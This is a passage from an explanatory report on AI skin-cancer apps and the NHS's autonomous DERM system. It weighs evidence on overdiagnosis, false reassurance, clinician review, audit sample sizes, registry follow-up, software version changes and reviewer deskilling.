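Even if the app finds more cancers, it may not save lives. Some cancers would never have caused harm, and finding one of these (overdiagnosis) leaves the patient with an operation and a scar but no benefit. In other cases the app brings the diagnosis forward by a few months without changing the outcome. About a third of the cancer and precancer claims among CZ users were for precancers, for which the researchers consider early detection less important. The claims did not show how many of the cancers were melanomas or how advanced they were.

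In the DSW trial, the median melanoma was 0.5 mm thick in the app group and 0.65 mm in the usual-care group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial had only about 55 melanomas in total, most of them thin, so it has almost no chance of detecting a difference in deaths.

Longer follow-up could normally help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. If the app only found cancers sooner, the usual-care group would catch up in later years, whereas overdiagnosed cancers would remain as a permanent excess in the app group. However, the researchers gave the usual-care group the app in the second year, so that group might catch up because the app led to more diagnoses, including of harmless cancers.

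Both groups then entered two more years of follow-up, which should have ended around December 2025. The registered plan includes counting the melanomas that the app had rated low-risk within the previous two years. Those results will be better evidence of the app's safety than the first-year totals.

### When a low-risk result keeps someone at home

In the pilot at three Dutch GP practices, Smak Gregoor and colleagues asked patients who had already contacted their GP whether the app's result would change their plans. Of the 28 with a benign lesion and a low-risk result, 15 (54%) said they would cancel the visit. With so few patients, the true share could be from about 36% to 70%.

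Wakkee's slides describe this as a potential 54% reduction in consultations for benign lesions, which is too high. That figure leaves out seven benign lesions that the app rated as high-risk. With those included, the 15 patients were 43% of the 35 with benign lesions. The 15 were also answering a hypothetical question. One patient who declined to join the study had actually used the app independently, received a low-risk result and decided not to see the GP, but a single case is weak evidence.

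SkinVision (2026) says that 80% of its Dutch primary-care users in early 2026 "received a low-risk indication and were reassured at home". According to a footnote in SkinVision's *Calculate your benefit*, 80% is the share of users who had a low-risk result, so it does not measure how many stayed at home. The company had feedback from 4,981 people after 86,955 low-risk checks.

Patients can't tell a correct low-risk result from a wrong one, so if half of those with harmless lesions stay at home after a low-risk result, half of those with cancer who get one may well stay at home too. In the pilot, one patient got a wrong low-risk result, for an actinic keratosis, and would still have gone to the GP, but a single case is almost no evidence of what others would do.

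Suppose 1,000 people are about to see their GP about a lesion, and 100 of them have skin cancer. This is close to the 10% given in the Dutch dermatologists' society (NVDV) paper *Standpunt artificial intelligence in mobile Health mHealth*. All of them first use an app as accurate as SkinVision was in the 785-lesion study, and 54% of those with a low-risk result cancel their appointment. About 340 people with harmless lesions and seven with cancer then stay at home, so the practice avoids nearly 50 visits for each person with cancer who cancels.

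The balance is different for people who had no plans to see a doctor. If 100 of them have cancer and 70% of those warned by the app make an appointment, 61 see a doctor because of the app. On these assumptions, more people with cancer see a doctor because of the app than stay away because of it, unless about nine in ten were already planning to go. Offering the app to people who have already decided to see their GP saves the most visits, but a wrong low-risk result also does the most harm in this group.

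A GP may still miss a skin cancer. NVDV puts GPs' sensitivity for skin cancer at about 40% and SkinVision's at 87%, but notes that nobody has compared them directly. The GPs in the pilot recognised eight of the ten cancers and precancers. They never changed their working diagnosis after seeing the app's result, but they changed the treatment plan for five patients. One of these changes led to a referral that identified a precancer, and another led to an unnecessary operation on a seborrhoeic keratosis.

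A Belgian model shows how an app can appear to save money while missing cancers. In *Cost-Effectiveness of an AI-Based Smartphone App*, Meertens, Willems and colleagues used a trial of 1,458 patients at Ghent University Hospital to compare an app pathway with usual care. The melanoma detection rate was 60% with the app and 87% without it. The app pathway cost €117 less, or about €430 less for each additional melanoma missed. Meertens and colleagues call for a longer-term analysis, which would need to include the cost of treating the missed melanomas later.

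A less accurate app could falsely reassure many more people. In a test of ten publicly available apps on clinic photographs, one missed all 20 melanomas, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test*.

Insurance claims are a poor way to find people who have been falsely reassured. Of the CZ users with only low-risk results, 331 had a claim for skin cancer that year. The app may have missed some of these cancers, but the claims don't identify the lesion, and the rate was about the same as among matched non-users. These 331 people had also reached a dermatologist, whereas someone who stayed at home with an undiagnosed melanoma would not appear in the claims.

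### Dermatologists who check before or after the user sees a result

During the CZ study, SkinVision's dermatologists checked every picture after the user had seen the AI's result. They upgraded 1,277 low-risk results, about one in 36. It is unclear how many of the upgraded lesions were cancers. A correction works only if the user reads it, and someone who has already booked an appointment may keep it even after being told not to worry.

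The panel no longer sees low-risk pictures, but the company still describes its assessments as "quality-checked by a panel of dermatologists". Users with a low-risk result could easily take this to mean a dermatologist had looked at their picture.

The British insurer Medicash also offers SkinVision and says that dermatologists verify the results. Corporate Adviser's *Medicash detects 1,000th skin cancer via SkinVision* reports 1,000 confirmed skin cancers among its policyholders since 2020. Without a comparison group, there is no way to know how many would have been diagnosed without the app.

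In a pilot of the British service Map My Mole, patients at three GP practices attached a small dermoscopy lens to their phones and uploaded photographs, which GPs reviewed with help from dermatologists before the patients got an answer. Patients waited an average of 47 hours for a report, and GP time fell from 20 minutes to three per patient, according to Medicom's *Smartphone dermoscopy boosts efficiency and patient satisfaction in skin cancer care*. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Mobile App Cuts Skin Cancer Referrals in Half, British Trial Shows* reports that hospital referrals fell by more than half. The pilot compared its results with the practices' 2023 data, so other changes may have contributed, and fewer referrals are an improvement only if the service did not miss more cancers.

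Having a clinician check each app result before the patient sees it avoids contradictory messages and gives every patient a clinician's opinion, but it takes far more clinician time. People in the Netherlands made over 600,000 SkinVision checks in 2025. Clinicians would need 10,000 hours to read those pictures at one minute each.

People seem to value having a dermatologist check an app's result. In a Dutch survey of 1,953 people, the median amount respondents would pay was €5 for an AI app alone, €20 for one with dermatologist input and €50 for a dermatologist in person, according to European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input*. In *Patient perceptions of artificial intelligence integration in dermatology*, 96 of 130 people would trust a dermatologist using AI over an app that disagreed, and two would trust the app.

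No published study appears to have randomly assigned real users to an app alone or an app with a clinician, then compared their visits and missed cancers. The closest is an online experiment, *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026), which showed 879 Dutch adults four imaginary app results, two from AI alone and two from AI supervised by a dermatologist. Average trust was 77 out of 100 with supervision and 66 without, and supervision raised the odds of a stronger intention to follow the advice by a factor of 1.7.

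For a low-risk result, following the advice meant not rushing to see a GP. Supervision by a dermatologist could therefore reduce GP visits, but it could also make patients more likely to trust a wrong low-risk result. Whether it makes patients safer depends on how many wrong results the dermatologist corrects, and an experiment with imaginary moles can't measure that. SkinVision could measure it by having dermatologists check the low-risk pictures of randomly chosen users, then looking for later cancers in the Dutch national pathology database, which the DSW trial already uses.

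## Finding missed cancers after deployment

When a hospital discharges patients on the AI result alone, it usually learns of a missed cancer only if the patient comes back, so it has to look for missed cancers to find them sooner. In Edge Health's analysis, patients who came back did so after 16 months on average. In that time, a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals a year and the invented group's figures would clear another 8,800 lesions without knowing about the missed cancer.

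| Method | What it can find | When | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists read a random sample of discharges | Cancers they can recognise in the photographs | Days or weeks after discharge | Cancers that look harmless, and moles nobody photographed |
| The hospital tracks repeat referrals | Lesions that patients bring back to the same service | Months or years | People who go elsewhere or never return |
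| Analysts link discharges to pathology and cancer registries | Confirmed cancers, whichever hospital diagnosed them | Months or years, plus delays in the records | Undiagnosed cancers, and often which lesion was the cancer |
| Patients and GPs report problems | Individual errors, including a photograph of the wrong mole | Whenever someone notices | Errors that nobody connects with the AI |

### How large an audit has to be

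Only the first method can find a missed cancer before it causes symptoms or visibly changes. But missed cancers are rare, so a small sample will contain very few. In the invented group, 30 of the 6,610 lesions the AI clears are cancers. A 5% sample is about 330 lesions and would include one or two of those cancers on average. If the dermatologist recognises 60% of the cancers, as NICE's assessors' estimate for second readers implies, about four in ten audits will find no cancers.

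If the AI's miss rate then doubled, the same audit would still find no cancers about one time in six. Finding two would be only weak evidence of the increase, because that also happens at the normal miss rate.

A sample of 2,500 cleared lesions would contain about 11 cancers at the normal rate and 23 at the doubled rate. If the dermatologist recognised all of them and the hospital investigated whenever an audit found 19 or more, the hospital would detect a doubling about 80% of the time and have a false alarm in about one audit in 40. A dermatologist who recognised only 60% of the cancers would need to read about 4,200 lesions to achieve the same results, nearly two-thirds of all those the AI clears.

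Few hospitals could audit 4,200 lesions alone. At the 30% discharge rate that NHS England expects, auditing 5% of discharged lesions would take 280,000 referrals to reach that number, or about five months of urgent referrals across England. Detecting a doubling in missed melanomas would be even harder because only seven or eight of the 30 missed cancers are melanomas. Even a perfect reader would need to review about 10,000 cleared lesions to notice it.

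A small local audit is still worth doing because it can find mistakes unrelated to the AI's accuracy. At one of the services Edge Health interviewed, the dermatologists also check the patient's identity and the lesion's location against the hospital record. The sample should be random. The software should hide DERM's results and mix in some lesions that DERM flagged. Otherwise, the dermatologist will know that DERM classified every lesion in the sample as benign.

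### The 660-lesion audit

NHS England's white paper includes Edge Health's example of a national audit. Dermatologists would take 660 lesions that DERM had called benign, from about 570 patients, and manage them as if DERM had flagged them. Edge Health chose this number to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the NPV for melanoma from 99.8% to 99%, which means a rise in missed melanomas from two to ten per 1,000 cleared lesions. Detecting a doubling, to four per 1,000, would require about 5,700 lesions, even with a perfect reader.

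Edge Health also simulated how soon repeated audits would detect a larger fall in NPV. Quarterly audits took an average of 109 days to detect a fall to 98%, 48 days for 97% and 45 days for 96%. These results offer little reassurance because the falls are so large. An AI with an NPV of 97% or 96% would be worse than discharging everyone unseen, which would give an NPV of 97.5%. At 98%, an AI with DERM's specificity would be missing about two-thirds of melanomas.

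The simulated audit also used a less sensitive test than the one behind the figure of 660. It raised an alarm only when the NPV was significantly below 99%, which requires about 13 melanomas in 660 lesions, compared with the normal one or two. If the NPV fell to exactly 99%, the audit would find six or seven melanomas on average and would hardly ever raise an alarm.

A larger audit would be affordable if hospitals shared it. Edge Health estimated that one 660-lesion audit would cost £38,301 nationally, including the resulting clinic visits and biopsies. At the same cost per lesion, auditing 5,700 lesions three times a year would cost about £1 million. By Edge Health's estimate, dropping the second read would gain that much in an area of just over two million people.

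National figures can hide a local problem. Birmingham supplied about a third of the lesions in Edge Health's data but 23 of the 40 melanomas that DERM did not flag. Edge Health could not explain this but suggested that the hospital's role as a specialist referral centre might have contributed. Birmingham may also have found more of its missed melanomas because it had used DERM for longer. The auditors should therefore report each hospital's results and how thoroughly it searched for missed melanomas.

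### Following discharged patients

The number of missed cancers found by tracking repeat referrals depends on how soon after discharge a patient must return for the cancer to count as missed. Thomas and colleagues set the limit at six months in their surveillance study of Birmingham and West Suffolk. They also described four lesions that had come back to the Birmingham service before the study began and proved to be cancer, two of them melanomas. Only one had returned within six months. DERM was not responsible for these discharges, because it had either sent the lesions to the hospital's dermatologists or not assessed them. But a six-month limit would also exclude most of DERM's own misses if those patients took as long to return.

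A longer time limit on returns includes more cancers that may have developed after discharge. Of the 24 returning lesions in Edge Health's analysis, 11 were melanomas, SCCs or BCCs. Seven of the 24 had a biopsy at both visits, with a benign result at the first and a suspicious one at the second. A hospital could report returns within six, 12 and 24 months, then show the original photographs to dermatologists who don't know the outcome. If they would have referred the patient, the AI probably missed something visible.

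Registry linkage also finds patients who went to another hospital. NICE suggests using the national cancer registry or the NHS's secure data environments, which combine GP and hospital records. Neither source is quick, and when Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) compared their results with national registry data in *Response*, the data ended in 2021. They also noted that BCC, the cancer DERM misses most often, is less well recorded than the others.

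A registry entry may record only that the patient had a melanoma on the trunk, so someone has to check whether it was the photographed mole. Some discharged patients will develop an unrelated skin cancer. Linking patients discharged by dermatologists to the registry too would show how often that happens.

One service that Edge Health interviewed planned to text patients six months after discharge to ask about any concerns. It had funding to study patients from both the ordinary and AI pathways, which would allow a comparison. The text could bring back someone whose mole has grown, but it won't help people who don't reply or can't see the lesion.

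NICE tells users to report device problems to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card Scheme. A few reports about the same fault can justify an investigation, but these reports can't show how often the AI misses cancer, because most people with a late diagnosis will never know that software was involved.

### Who holds the data

Skin Analytics holds most of the surveillance data, and researchers have to ask the company for the data behind Thomas and colleagues' 2023 study. The company sends quarterly performance reports to its partner hospitals and convenes a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert to review each known false negative. The panel decides whether the AI performed badly, the lesion looked unusual or staff should have excluded it. In the 2023 study, DERM had classified two deposits of melanoma beneath the skin as benign, and the panel decided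 that they had not been suitable for the service. Identifying the reason for a miss helps staff prevent the same error, but a hospital should still count such cases as missed by the pathway.

Outside organisations commissioned the evaluations by Edge Health and Unity Insights, and Skin Analytics says that outsiders have audited much of its published data. The two consultancies chose their own methods, but Edge Health's national analysis relied on data from the company, so it couldn't find any missed cancers that were absent from that data.

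Under NICE's plan, as updated in March 2026, Skin Analytics is responsible for collecting and analysing the evidence, and NICE checks once a year that it is doing so. NICE also asks which version of DERM was tested and how the company will monitor future updates. The plan lists diagnostic accuracy among the data to collect, but not cancers found later in discharged patients, which would be the most direct evidence of harm.

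NHS England promised an independent data oversight group to advise on what to measure and how to design the studies, and NICE now says that the group exists. Its stated role does not include holding the data or analysing them. NHS England also wants trusts to collect data with Skin Analytics, but the company tells hospitals that it alone has a duty to generate evidence and that they can choose whether to take part. If only the keenest hospitals take part, their results may be better than those elsewhere. The oversight group would be more useful if every site using the AI autonomously had to send it a list of discharged patients, which it could link to the registry without going through the company.

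### When earlier results stop applying

DERM's algorithm changes only when the company releases a new version, because it does not learn from the patients it assesses, but a new version can change its performance substantially. Between versions A and B, specificity for benign lesions in Birmingham rose from 49% to 73%, while the share of cancers, precancers and unusual moles that DERM flagged fell from 93% to 87%.

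A new version also tends to look safer than the old one at first, because its missed cancers have had less time to appear. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in *Commentary*, noted that the share of referrals with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% with version A to 8.0% with version B in Birmingham, and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk. They suspected that many of the later cancers were missing from the data. In their reply, Thomas and colleagues blamed delays in biopsies and results, denied counting pending cases as benign, and accepted that more missed cancers might emerge. A fair comparison would follow each version's patients for the same length of time.

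Small samples are another problem. Version 4.0.1 missed no melanomas in Edge Health's data, but it had assessed only 586 lesions. At the overall rate, about 15 of those would be melanomas, and a version that missed 18% of melanomas would still have a 5% chance of catching all 15. Before switching versions, a hospital could ask the company to run the old and new ones on the same stored photographs. A dermatologist could then review every lesion whose label changed from suspicious to benign. This takes much less work than a random audit and focuses on the lesions where the update could cause a cancer to be missed.

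Equipment can change without anyone deciding to change it. A routine audit in Thomas and colleagues' study found that staff had taken a small number of pictures with an unapproved dermoscope. DERM-003 showed that the choice of phone can change DERM's specificity. A hospital should record the phone, lens and software version with each picture so it can trace a problem to its cause.

Changes in referrals can hide a decline in the AI's performance. If GPs began sending more low-risk patients and the share with cancer fell from 6% to 3%, the invented group would contain 300 cancers instead of 600. If the AI also began missing 10% of cancers instead of 5%, it would still miss 30. An audit would find about 4.4 cancers per 1,000 cleared lesions, compared with 4.5 before, so the AI would appear not to have changed. Auditors therefore need to track what share of all referrals prove to be cancer, as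 well as what share of discharges do.

Some warning signs appear within weeks. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, which covers medical AI in general, recommends monitoring late diagnoses and changes in the AI's inputs and outputs. If an AI that normally clears 66% of lesions clears 71% of the next 1,000, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI may have started clearing riskier lesions, or the patients may be healthier, but the hospital can look for the cause without waiting for a patient to return with a missed cancer.

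### Checking the reviewers

Hospitals that keep a second read have to monitor the readers too. The easiest measure is how often each reader overturns the AI. After 300 cases, a hospital can estimate a rate of 40% to within about six percentage points. NICE suggests that the company track disagreement over time to check for automation bias. A reader whose rate falls from 40% to 10% may have started to trust the AI too much or learned to stop sending back harmless moles.

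The hospital needs to know how many cancers the reader catches, but there are too few real cases to measure this. Someone who reads 2,000 lesions the AI has cleared in a year will see about nine cancers, and the hospital may never learn about the ones they miss. It could instead insert test cases with known diagnoses. If these included 50 cancers and the reader caught 45, the measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a confidence interval from about 78% to 97%.

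The test cases should be cancers that the AI cleared, since obvious melanomas would make the test too easy. Skin Analytics already has some, because the data it gave NICE included 100 cleared cancers. The software must present these cases like any others and stop the reader's decision from affecting a real patient's care. Adding 50 cancers to 2,000 reads would make cancer about six times as common as usual, so readers might become more alert than normal.

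Readers may also lose skill if they rely on the AI. Some evidence for this comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Finding a growth on a moving video also differs from judging a photograph of a mole.

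Autonomous discharge could also weaken dermatologists' skills, because they would see far fewer ordinary moles. If the AI's performance falls seriously, Edge Health suggests several responses, including temporarily bringing back a full second read, which requires enough dermatologists who are still used to reading every kind of lesion. *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* reports a 75% reduction in clinician processing time. If a trust reassigns all of that time, it may have nobody free to take over. Sharing the random audit among all the dermatologists would keep them in practice, provided they read the photographs without seeing the AI's answer.
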